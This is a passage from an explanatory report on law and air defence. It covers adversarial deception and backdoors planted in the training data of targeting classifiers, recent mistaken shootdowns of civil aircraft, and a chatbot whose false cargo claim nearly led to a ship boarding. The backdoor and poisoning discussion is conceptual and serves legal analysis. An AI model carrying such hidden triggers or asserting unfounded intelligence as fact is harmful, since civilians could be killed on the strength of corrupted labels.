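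One could object that ordinary ruses can also foreseeably endanger civilians. A decoy tank beside a village may draw fire onto the village, yet Additional Protocol I lists decoys among the lawful ruses. Kwik could reply that soldiers can inspect a decoy, whereas nobody can see a change of a few pixel values. That distinction is weaker in air defence, where the crew may see only an icon in either case.

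How much an adversary can foresee depends on how directly it controls the result. Someone who corrupts a model's training data may not know when or where the deployer will use the model. Kwik gives the example of an adversary who tampers with a system a month before its planned use, making it more prone to fire. He considers the harm too uncertain for the tampering to count as an attack, though it may breach the duty of constant care. A backdoor is a hidden weakness that an adversary plants during training and triggers later. It is the most likely of these methods to count as an attack, because the adversary largely controls when the error happens and what it is.

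The framework is still one scholar's proposal. More than two years later, Boothby hoped that Kwik's new research project would help clarify the cases between full control and mere deflection.

### What the deployer still owes

The deployer keeps some duties even if the adversary is the attacker. According to Kwik, the deployer must monitor its systems, intervene if they unexpectedly endanger civilians, and make them resilient to deception. For an air defence unit, this could mean retesting the software when researchers publish a new method of attack, and suspending automatic firing if an aircraft's label changes without explanation.

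If the deployer is the attacker, it must meet the full duties of verification, proportionality and precaution, despite the adversary's misconduct. A party that attacks a target surrounded by human shields must still count the shields as civilians, and Kwik applies the same principle to a deployer that faces deception. A deployer that releases a badly corrupted system may be responsible for an indiscriminate attack.

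Kwik limits the deployer's responsibility to deceptions that it could foresee and identify. How that limit applies is debatable, because the deployer of an air defence system may be unable to predict a particular deceptive pattern but could hardly claim that the general danger was unforeseeable. Researchers have known since 2013 that such patterns exist, and the Pentagon's directive mentions adversarial attacks.

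Deployers may also have a legal duty to protect a weapon from hackers. Cyber Law Toolkit argues that "feasible precautions" could include this protection, since a hacked missile endangers civilians as much as a badly aimed one. It concedes that States have not explicitly accepted such a duty and that no one can make a system completely secure.

Responsibility is even harder to assign when a crew confirms the target. Kwik points out in a 2024 article for Articles of War that when software only advises a person, the deception does not directly cause the harm, because the person makes the final decision. He suggests asking whether it was reasonable for the operator to follow the advice, and whether the adversary could foresee that the operator would. A crew would have little excuse if it ignored a live feed showing a civil flight, but a better one if it had a false label, no radio reply and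 a minute to decide, especially if its superiors had trained it to trust the software.

### Three versions of the airliner case

If the adversary wants the airliner destroyed, perhaps to discredit the deployer, and makes the system report a bomber, the result is a civilian false positive. Both Kwik and the Oslo Manual would hold the adversary responsible for the attack. The deception is technically demanding because it requires a targeted attack.

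The location of the airliner could change the legal result. Cyber Law Toolkit describes a State that hacks an incoming missile and steers it into its own civilians so it can accuse the enemy of a war crime. The Toolkit concludes that the State has violated its own people's right to life under human rights law, but has not carried out an attack under IHL because it did not direct the violence against its enemy. The same reasoning would probably apply to an adversary that tricked the deployer into shooting down an airliner in the adversary's own airspace. It is less clear how the law would treat the downing of a neutral country's airliner.

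Now suppose the adversary only wants the deployer to waste missiles. It makes the system mistake other aircraft for bombers and does not care which ones, although it knows a busy airway crosses the area. Under Kwik's framework, the adversary is attacking, so it must consider whether the likely deaths would be excessive and do what it can to reduce the risk, such as waiting until the airway is empty. If it cannot keep the fire away from airliners, the attack may be indiscriminate and therefore illegal. Under the Oslo Manual, the deployer is still the attacker, so only the deployer has a duty to weigh proportionality, even though it does not know about the deception. Kwik's approach protects the passengers better here because it gives that duty to the adversary, which does know.

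In a third version, the adversary corrupts some training data only to make the deployer's software less accurate. A year later, in another region, the software mislabels an airliner as a bomber. Kwik would probably not treat this as the adversary's attack, because the adversary could not have foreseen the circumstances. The deployer is the attacker, and it had a year to test its system. If it tested thoroughly and the crew took every feasible precaution, the deployer may not have breached IHL, and the adversary may have breached only its duty of constant care. The deployer's State might still be responsible under Article 3 bis, which has no express exception for mistakes.

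### Proving who caused the error

These distinctions depend on what the adversary knew and wanted, which is hard to prove. Kwik suggests inferring it from technical evidence, much as a criminal court infers intent from what the accused did. A hidden trigger whose only effect is to make the software report airliners as bombers would be strong evidence of a plan to have an airliner shot down. A general loss of accuracy would be weaker evidence, because it could serve several purposes.

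The deployer is probably the only party that can examine the system, so Kwik urges deployers to keep proper records and review each deployment afterwards. Because the deployer also has a motive to blame someone else, its account would be more credible if independent investigators could see the stored images, the exact software version and whatever the crew saw on their screens. They could then run the software on the recorded images and on comparable unaltered ones. If only the recorded images produced the label "bomber", the alteration was probably the cause. The test would not show who made the alteration, or whether the crew would have held fire without it.

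Governments often keep such evidence secret, and Iran's investigation of the 2020 shootdown left out the military's role. An accused adversary could also deny that it meant any harm. In Articles of War's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026), Samuel White, Kwik and Dora Velenczei note that a State might claim its own AI learned to deceive without anyone planning it. Testing that claim would require access to the adversary's system as well.

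In another of the Cyber Law Toolkit's scenarios, two States fight for control of a missile through its computer network, and even a full investigation cannot establish who had control at the last moment when someone could have prevented the crash. According to the Toolkit, a State may still bear some responsibility if it could have predicted that its interference would put civilians at greater risk.

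Kwik accepts that proof will often be lacking, and says his framework is mainly for parties that act in good faith and want to know their duties in advance. It offers much less protection against a State that wants an airliner shot down and expects to deny its part.

### Military aircraft that look civil

In the reverse deception, a military aircraft passes for a civil one and exploits airliners' legal protection. *Emerging Technology and Perfidy in Armed Conflict* (Henderson, den Dulk and Lewis, 2015) explains that, in a war between States, customary law requires a military aircraft to carry an external mark of its nationality and military character before it may lawfully attack. Henderson and colleagues found no similar rule for aircraft in conflicts with non-State groups. Warships, by contrast, may fly a false flag until they open fire, but they may not pose as passenger ships carrying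 civilians.

A violation of the ban on perfidy is harder to establish than a violation of the marking rule, because the attacker must intend to exploit the enemy's belief in a legal protection, and the deception must lead to death, injury or capture. In a war between States, an unmarked bomber that posed as an airliner and destroyed an empty building would break the marking rule but not the ban on perfidy. Lawyers also disagree about whether disguising equipment can be perfidy, and they have published opposite answers about the reported killing of the Hezbollah leader Imad Mughniyah in 2008 by a bomb hidden in what looked like a civilian vehicle.

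*US attacked narco-boat with aircraft that looked like a civilian plane* (Savage, Schmitt and colleagues, New York Times, January 2026) reported that the Pentagon had used a secret aircraft, painted to look civilian, to attack a boat in the Caribbean in September 2025. The strike killed 11 people, whom the Trump administration accused of smuggling drugs. Officials' accounts summarised in Human Rights Watch's *New Questions on September US Boat Strike* (2026) describe an aircraft with no visible military markings and with its weapons hidden inside the fuselage. Two people familiar with the matter confirmed to the Associated Press that the aircraft looked civilian. AP's *Plane used in boat strike off Venezuela* (2026) adds that the disguise appears to conflict with the Pentagon's manual on the law of war, which prohibits troops from pretending to be civilians in combat.

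The Pentagon's press secretary, Kingsley Wilson, responded that the military uses "a wide array of standard and nonstandard aircraft depending on mission requirements". Wilson said each aircraft goes through a rigorous process before use to ensure that it complies with the law of armed conflict, according to a New York Times report copied on the website of Airwars, which monitors civilian harm. Wilson did not explain in the statement why this aircraft looked civilian. Anna Kelly, a White House spokeswoman, defended the strike but did not specifically address perfidy.

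Whether the strike was perfidious depends on facts that are not public. The administration claims to be in an armed conflict with drug traffickers. If it is, the marking rule would not apply because the enemy is not a State, but the ban on treacherous killing probably would. Critics would then have to show that the disguise was meant to make the people on the boat believe they were safe. The aircraft reportedly came from a covert surveillance fleet, so it may have been painted that way for another reason. If there was no armed conflict, the ban on perfidy does not apply, and the strike would have to meet the much stricter peacetime limits on killing.

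Such disguises could endanger airliners whether or not they are legal. EurAsian Times (2026) quotes a US Navy handbook's warning that "attacking enemy forces while posing as a civilian puts all civilians at hazard". An air defence crew can safely trust a civil appearance only if hostile aircraft rarely fake it. Gennadi Osipovich said he gave no weight to the civil appearance of Korean Air Lines 007, and that attitude becomes more reasonable as armed forces disguise their aircraft more often. The Caribbean strike hit a small boat rather than a country with air defences, so its effect on air defence crews elsewhere is uncertain.

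### Whether anyone can betray a machine's trust

A disguised aircraft may need to deceive only software. If a bomber makes an automatic air defence system label it an airliner and hold fire, no person has been led to trust the aircraft. Lawyers disagree about whether it is perfidious for the bomber to then attack.

The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017) on cyber operations reports that its experts split over a similar case, in which an attacker kills an enemy by deceiving the computer in a pacemaker. Most thought this would violate the ban on perfidy, while a minority held that only a human can have confidence in something. Sean Price, in a 2020 article for the Harvard National Security Journal, sides with the minority. Article 37 refers to an adversary who is led "to believe" something, and computers store and process information without believing anything. The elements of the crime at the International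 Criminal Court also require the attacker to win the confidence of "one or more persons".

Price also opposes extending the ban to machines. He argues that other rules already protect medical computer systems and recognised emblems, and that almost everything in cyberspace is civilian, so a military program can hardly hide there without looking civilian. That last argument is much less convincing for aircraft, because a bomber can avoid detection in many ways without posing as an airliner.

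White, Kwik and Velenczei take the opposite view in their June 2026 article. They imagine a convoy of uncrewed vehicles that an AI surveillance system classifies as medical. A second system accepts the classification and withholds fire, and minutes later the convoy launches drones that kill the defenders. They argue that the machines relied on the signal in the only sense that matters, because they held back an otherwise lawful attack. In their view, the ban exists to keep signals of protection reliable, whether a person or a machine reads them.

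Kwik preferred the narrower reading in 2024, when he wrote that machines cannot be fooled because they only execute their programming. He has since changed his mind, and the question remains unsettled.

The disagreement mainly affects weapons that fire without human approval. If a false "airliner" label appears on a screen and an operator holds fire because of it, the bomber's side has deceived a person, and even Price's definition could cover what follows. Intent is also a problem, because an adversary may know that a pattern stops the enemy's system from firing without knowing which label the system gives. That adversary is harder to accuse of abusing civil status than one that deliberately chose the label "airliner".

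White, Kwik and Velenczei worry most about a "compliance paradox". The more reliably a system spares anything it classifies as protected, the more an enemy gains by faking protected status. If the law allowed such deception, deployers would have a reason to build systems that give less weight to signs of protection. An air defence system built that way would be harder for a disguised bomber to deceive, but more likely to fire on a real airliner.

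## Recent cases of civil aircraft taken for threats, 2024 to 2026

Drones have given air defence units a new reason to fire at aircraft they cannot identify. Since December 2024, forces guarding against drones have hit one airliner and shot at another civil aircraft, and officials have acknowledged both incidents. Danish soldiers may also have fired while an airliner passed overhead, and press reports blame a Russian missile for the loss of a light aircraft.

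| Date | Aircraft | Who fired | What officials accept | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 December 2024 | Azerbaijan Airlines 8243, Embraer 190 | Russian air defences | Unintentional strike | 38 |
| 28 September 2025 | Possibly a Widerøe Dash 8 airliner | Danish soldiers | The shots may have coincided with the airliner's passage | None |
| March 2026 | Light aircraft near Kolomna, Russia | Reportedly a Russian missile unit | Cause not confirmed | 2 |
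| 28 May 2026 | Civil aircraft bound for Ben Gurion Airport | Israeli troops | Soldiers mistook it for a drone | None |

Official statements and press accounts of these cases mention no use of AI in the decision to fire and no attempt to make an aircraft look hostile. That is only weak evidence that the units used no AI, because the forces involved have said little about their equipment.

### What drones changed

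The crews that fired by mistake in 1988 and 2003 were watching for fighters and missiles, which are usually fast. A drone may be small, slow and low, and may appear over an airport or barracks far from any front line. An airliner coming in to land is also slow and low, so it has more in common with a drone than with an attacking fighter.

Drones also mean that more people decide whether to fire. A missile crew normally has radar, IFF equipment and a link to a headquarters, although these failed in several of the earlier shootdowns. In Denmark and the West Bank, troops on the ground fired, and the published accounts do not mention any such equipment.

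### Azerbaijan Airlines 8243

Azerbaijan Airlines Flight 8243 left Baku for Grozny, the capital of Chechnya, with 67 people on board. It crashed across the Caspian Sea near Aktau, Kazakhstan, so Kazakhstan led the investigation. AZERTAC's *Brief of the preliminary report of the investigation*, a summary from the Azerbaijani government, states that the aircraft was airworthy and that both engines ran until the crash. After two failed attempts to land at Grozny in bad weather, the captain decided to return to Baku. The cockpit recorder then recorded two noises from outside, 24 seconds apart. All three hydraulic systems, which move the aircraft's control surfaces, failed within about half a minute.

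Investigators found holes in the fuselage, mostly near the tail, and objects in the wreckage that did not belong to the aircraft. The Kremlin had initially blamed a bird strike, according to Global Voices' *‘Foreign metal objects’ led to the crash of Azerbaijan Airlines flight* (2025). One of the pilots had also suggested this at first, but the preliminary report noted no evidence of a bird strike.

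Kazakhstan's interim statement of December 2025 attributed the damage "presumably" to fragments of a warhead, according to Tengrinews' *AZAL plane crash near Aktau*. The investigators could not establish the warhead's origin and found no traces of explosives on the foreign objects. They ruled out an explosion of the aircraft's oxygen cylinders.

Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, had given a more specific account two months earlier, in remarks published in an official transcript by the President of Azerbaijan. He said that Russian forces were tracking three Ukrainian drones that night and that the air defence system had a technical malfunction. He said two missiles exploded about 10 metres from the airliner, perhaps because they self-destructed. Putin thought that debris, not warhead fragments, had done most of the damage, but Kazakhstan's investigators presumed otherwise.

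In a joint statement of 15 April 2026, Russia and Azerbaijan attributed the crash to an "unintentional strike by an air defense system" and announced that they had agreed on compensation, as TASS's *Russia, Azerbaijan reach agreement on resolving aftermath of AZAL plane crash* reports. The agreement ended a dispute of almost 16 months. This is further evidence against the assumption that a mistaken shootdown is likely to lead to war, although the two countries call each other allies and were not in a nuclear crisis with each other.

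The agreement establishes who fired but not why. An "unintentional strike" could mean that a crew mistook the airliner for a drone and aimed at it, or that the crew fired at a real drone and the missiles exploded near the airliner instead. Only the first would be a misidentification. Putin's mention of a malfunction does not show which happened, and neither his account nor the joint statement describes what the crew saw on its screens.

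Kazakhstan's final report might answer this. At a briefing in March 2026, a deputy prime minister said the commission had received all the expert findings and its conclusions would follow in the coming months, according to The Astana Times' *AZAL Plane Crash Investigation Near Aktau Enters Final Stage* (2026). There was no public sign of the report by autumn.

### The shots at Borris

On 28 September 2025, Danish soldiers at the Borris firing range in western Jutland fired 43 shots at what they believed was a drone. They were protecting Ukrainian pilots, and suspected drones had been disrupting Danish airports for days. In its first report, the Defence Command put the shooting at 8.20 pm, about ten minutes after an airliner passed over. The chief of defence, Michael Hyldgaard, said nobody had fired at a manned aircraft.

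The Danish broadcaster TV2 found evidence that the shooting happened before the official time of 8.20 pm. *‘They just shot at a plane’* (sUAS News, 2026), which relays TV2's findings, quotes a text message that a local resident sent at 8.09 pm: "They just shot at a plane over the Borris camp". Flight data shows that a Widerøe Dash 8 on its way to Billund had crossed the range at 2,800 metres between 8.06 and 8.07 pm. A second witness saw the aircraft at about that time and called the police at 8.15 pm to report gunfire.

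The defence minister, Jeppe Bruus, asked for a review. According to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, which relays a report by the French news agency AFP, the army now accepts that the soldiers fired earlier than it had first said, and does not rule out that they fired while the airliner was passing. It still maintains that they were shooting at what they thought was a drone. The review therefore establishes only that the soldiers may have fired as the airliner passed. Witnesses and journalists infer that the soldiers aimed at the airliner, which is reasonable but not established.

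According to the army, the object was only 150 to 200 metres up. It may seem unlikely that anyone could confuse a drone at that height with an airliner at 2,800 metres, but a person looking up at night cannot measure distance. What the eye registers is an angle and how quickly it changes:

$$\theta \approx \frac{w}{d}, \qquad \omega \approx \frac{v}{d}.$$

Here $w$ is the object's width, $v$ its speed across the line of sight, $d$ its distance, $\theta$ its apparent size and $\omega$ its apparent speed. A Dash 8 has a wingspan of about 28 metres, so from 2,800 metres below it appears slightly wider than the full moon. A drone 1.75 metres across would appear equally wide at 175 metres. If the airliner was flying at 120 metres per second, it would also have seemed to cross the sky as fast as that drone flying at 7.5 metres per second, or 27 kilometres per hour. An observer who already expected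 a drone could easily have judged the lights to be small, slow and close.

A radar or laser rangefinder would have removed the ambiguity by measuring the distance. The public flight data that journalists used afterwards would also have shown an airliner overhead to anyone who checked it before firing. For software classifying the object from a single camera, the image would have been as ambiguous as it was for the soldiers unless another sensor measured the distance.

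As with Iran Air 655, the first official account contained an error that favoured the people who fired. Nothing published suggests that the Danish army misstated the time deliberately, but outsiders corrected the error only because the shooting took place near a village and below a flight whose details anyone could look up.

### Kolomna and Beit El

The evidence about the light aircraft near Moscow is much weaker. Dagens, a news site that relays The Independent and The Sun, reports that Russian air defences mistook the aircraft for a Ukrainian drone near Kolomna and shot it down. Both people on board died, including Pavel Koshkin, who was known online for his flying. Experts The Sun consulted thought the damage pointed to a missile, and early analysis suggested the short-range Tor system. Russian authorities had not confirmed the cause.

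A missile factory stands nearby, so an air defence unit there could plausibly have been nervous. A light aircraft is also closer in size and speed to a long-range attack drone than an airliner is. The blogger Igor Volkov blamed exhausted operators and said that Koshkin always flew with his transponder on and a flight plan filed. If that was true of this flight, the unit either did not receive the evidence that should have protected the aircraft or was not convinced by it. However, Volkov was describing Koshkin's habits, and no official record confirms his account.

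On 28 May 2026, Israeli troops near the settlement of Beit El in the occupied West Bank fired at a civil aircraft on its way to Ben Gurion Airport after mistaking it for a drone. The military admitted the mistake within a day. Arnaout and Demir (2026), citing The Times of Israel, write that residents had reported several unidentified drones and that the army had sent soldiers to look for them. There were no reports of injuries or damage, and the military did not specify what weapon the soldiers had used.

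Two circumstances may explain the error. Controllers had moved the airport approach eastward, so aircraft were passing over Beit El at a relatively low height. A police drone was also flying in the area, and the military was investigating whether it had prompted the residents' reports. If it had, other Israeli authorities already had an explanation for both the reports and the low-flying aircraft. The soldiers needed someone to pass that information on, and a better recognition system would not have supplied it.

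### A target the pilot could not confirm

By contrast, a Swedish fighter pilot over Poland decided not to fire on 20 November 2026. Russia was attacking Ukraine with missiles and drones, and Polish authorities assessed 11 approaching objects as potential threats. Meier (2026), in *Swedish Gripen cleared to shoot down Russian missile over Poland*, reports that the pilot pursued one that commanders had provisionally identified as a Kh-101 cruise missile. The weather was bad, and the pilot could not confirm what it was by eye or with the aircraft's electro-optical sensors.

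According to a Polish general, Ireneusz Nowak, a NATO air operations centre at Uedem in Germany had already authorised pilots to use their weapons if they could meet set conditions for identification and engagement. The Swedish military confirmed the mission and the poor visibility but did not disclose the authorisation.

Three objects entered Poland and fell in the south-east, and the defence minister identified one as a Kh-101 missile. Nobody was hurt, but that was partly luck, and holding fire could have led to deaths if a missile had hit a town. The incident also shows how hard identification can be, even on the ground. Officials at first took an object that fell near Rudnik nad Sanem for a second missile, but that judgement was preliminary while investigators examined the debris.

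The rule worked because it required the pilot to check a label that someone else had supplied. Radar operators had provisionally called the object a missile, but the pilot was not allowed to fire on that label alone. The rule would also protect a mislabelled airliner if the pilot could get close enough to see it, but a missile battery's crew usually can't inspect a target this way.

Poland had relaxed its procedures earlier in the year. They now allow some engagements without visual identification if the unit meets other requirements for identifying the threat, and they also apply to allied aircraft protecting Polish airspace. The change is understandable because cruise missiles can arrive in weather that prevents visual identification. The risk to airliners depends largely on what can replace the pilot's visual check. If an automatic label from a camera or radar could count towards the requirements,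 a deceived classifier might influence a decision to fire that it could not influence under a strict visual rule. Meier's article does not indicate that Poland accepts such labels.

### What software decides and who may fire

Little official information is available on how far air defences use machine learning to identify aircraft. The camera system around Washington, D.C., is one example in service, but the published inputs to automatic identification on Aegis and Patriot do not include images. The Government Accountability Office's survey of the Pentagon's AI projects does not establish that any of them classifies aircraft for an air defence weapon.

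The recent incidents do not fill this gap. The published accounts of Borris and Beit El describe soldiers who fired at something they had seen, and those of the two Russian cases do not explain how the missile units classified their targets. Many counter-drone products may contain a learned classifier, but a sales description would not show whether a unit had switched it on or used it in deciding to fire.

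The evidence about who may authorise fire is better, at least in Europe. According to Forsvaret (2026), the Danish armed forces' evaluation of their response to drones, military units mostly work under police command when they counter drones in civilian areas, such as around an airport. If the police want a unit to use force, they must request police powers for it, and the defence minister must approve them. Several people are therefore involved before a unit can fire, which may be slow when a drone is already over a runway. Borris is a military range, so those rules may not have applied there.

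Over Poland, NATO left the final decision to the pilot, subject to conditions. The accounts of the shootings in Denmark, the West Bank and Russia do not identify who gave permission to fire. Investigators should find out who did in each case, because a rule about who can authorize fire protects an airliner only if the people with the weapons have to follow it.

### A false cargo and a boarding party

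AI did play a documented part in a different near miss in 2026, involving a ship. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* summarises CNN's reporting, which relied on four unnamed sources. During the conflict with Iran, an American intelligence analyst asked a chatbot about data related to a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot combined classified and public information and produced the false conclusion that the ship was carrying components for nuclear weapons. There is no sign that anyone deceived the chatbot.

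The analyst missed the error and used AI again to put the finding into the standard format. Commanders treated the report as accurate. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were preparing when officials looked at the report more closely, discovered that a chatbot had produced its contents, and halted the operation.

Human review caught the mistake, but only after the analyst and the commanders had let it through. They could have questioned the claim, but nothing in the report's standard format suggested that they should. The later review succeeded because someone checked the claim's source instead of judging whether the finished report looked sound. An air defence crew that sees only an icon marked "hostile" has the same problem as those commanders.

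The officials also had time to check. A cargo ship takes days to cross a sea, so a review that began after the operation had started could still finish before anyone acted at sea. The captain of the Vincennes had less than four minutes. The episode is therefore good evidence that checking the source of a claim can work, but not that a crew could do it during an engagement. CNN's sources also said that similar errors had happened before and that the American services have no common guidelines for catching AI mistakes in identifying and selecting targets.

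### Losing satellite navigation

Flight 8243 had trouble with navigation long before it was hit. According to a timeline in Aviation Safety Network's *Unlawful Interference Embraer ERJ-190AR 4K-AZ65, Wednesday 25 December 2024*, the crew reported losing both GPS receivers at 04:25 Universal Time. A terrain warning followed 12 minutes later. The crew asked to approach Grozny using a ground radio beacon, an older and less precise method. The approach was unstable, and the aircraft also lost its automatic guidance along the route during it. The crew broke off the landing and at 04:53 again reported having no GPS.

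Airliners can navigate without GPS, but losing it gives the crew more work and may leave them less sure of the aircraft's exact position, sometimes in cloud and close to the ground. The danger is that the aircraft strays without the pilots knowing, as Korean Air Lines 007 did.

There is no published finding that Flight 8243 was in the wrong place when the missiles exploded, but its navigation problems may have kept it longer over a city that was expecting drones. Although the official summary attributes both failed landings to the weather, the loss of GPS cannot have made the first approach any easier, and each attempt kept the aircraft over the city. The aircraft lost its main flight controls about 48 minutes after the first report of GPS loss.

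Kazakhstan's investigators treated the interference as a hazard in itself. Their preliminary report recommended that airlines and aviation authorities assess the risk of flying in regions with recorded GPS loss, according to Meduza's *Kazakhstan releases preliminary report on Azerbaijan Airlines plane crash* (2025). Airlines can follow this advice without waiting for a military to explain the signal loss, because their own crews can tell them where it happens.

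### Closing the sky in time

The most direct way to protect an airliner is to keep it away from places where units may fire. At Grozny, the signal to close the airspace came too late for Flight 8243, which lost its main flight controls at 05:13:32. A coordinating controller told the tower about "Kovyor", the Russian signal for closing airspace, about eight minutes later, at 05:21:42.

Controllers have to close airspace well before any shooting starts, because aircraft already inside need time to leave. A jet flying at 150 metres per second takes about five and a half minutes to cover 50 kilometres. If a missile unit receives permission to fire at the same moment as controllers receive the closure order, every airliner in the area is at risk until it leaves. It is safer if the unit may not fire at unidentified aircraft until controllers report that the area is clear. A surprise attack may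 not allow that, but the unit still needs to know which civil flights remain inside.

Russian forces seem to have had some warning, since Putin said they were tracking drones that had crossed the border that night. It is not public when the unit near Grozny went on alert, or who held the closure order during those eight minutes. Global Voices reports that Azerbaijan's president, Ilham Aliyev, said another of the airline's flights had received a warning ten days earlier. If so, the military and civil controllers had a channel that could work faster, and on 25 December somebody used it too late.

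Denmark and Norway closed the airspace at Copenhagen and Oslo airports in September 2025 because of suspected drones. The closures mainly protected aircraft from collisions, but they also kept passengers away from any attempt to shoot a drone down. Norwegian Air Shuttle (2025) reported that close to 40 per cent of its cancellations that month came during or just after the closures. The airline still operated 99.1 per cent of its scheduled flights, so these cancellations affected roughly one in every 280. That is a small share for one month, but it would rise quickly if airports closed for every reported light in the sky.

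Nobody can say whether those closures prevented an accident, because a successful closure leaves nothing to investigate. A late closure may be followed by a crash and a published investigation, so the public evidence makes airspace closure look less effective than it probably is.

### Warnings and coordination before the flight

An airline can also decide not to fly over or near a conflict zone, and ICAO's Doc 10084 is a guidance manual on assessing the risk of such flights. The government that controls the airspace usually knows most about the danger, but it may be reluctant to admit that its own air defences are part of it. Airlines and their national regulators therefore need to judge the risk for themselves.

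There were grounds for such a judgement before Flight 8243 took off. Drones had struck Grozny on 4 and 12 December, and flights entering Russian airspace had repeatedly lost GPS. Azerbaijan Airlines suspended its flights to Grozny only after the crash, and two days later it stopped flying to eight more Russian cities. Other airlines also cancelled routes to Russia. These decisions reduced the risk to later passengers, but most of the information behind them had been available earlier in the month.

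The cases at Borris and Beit El both called for civil-military coordination on the day, so that soldiers with permission to fire knew which flights were due overhead, their heights and any route changes. A unit guarding a fixed site might need only an open line to the nearest control centre and a rule to call it before shooting. A conflict zone warning would have done little in either case, because Denmark was at peace and the aircraft near Beit El was following a path controllers had chosen.

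The Kazakh commission set up a working group to study risk assessment under Doc 10084, including how civil and military authorities work together. In December 2025 the commission was still waiting for the group's final report.
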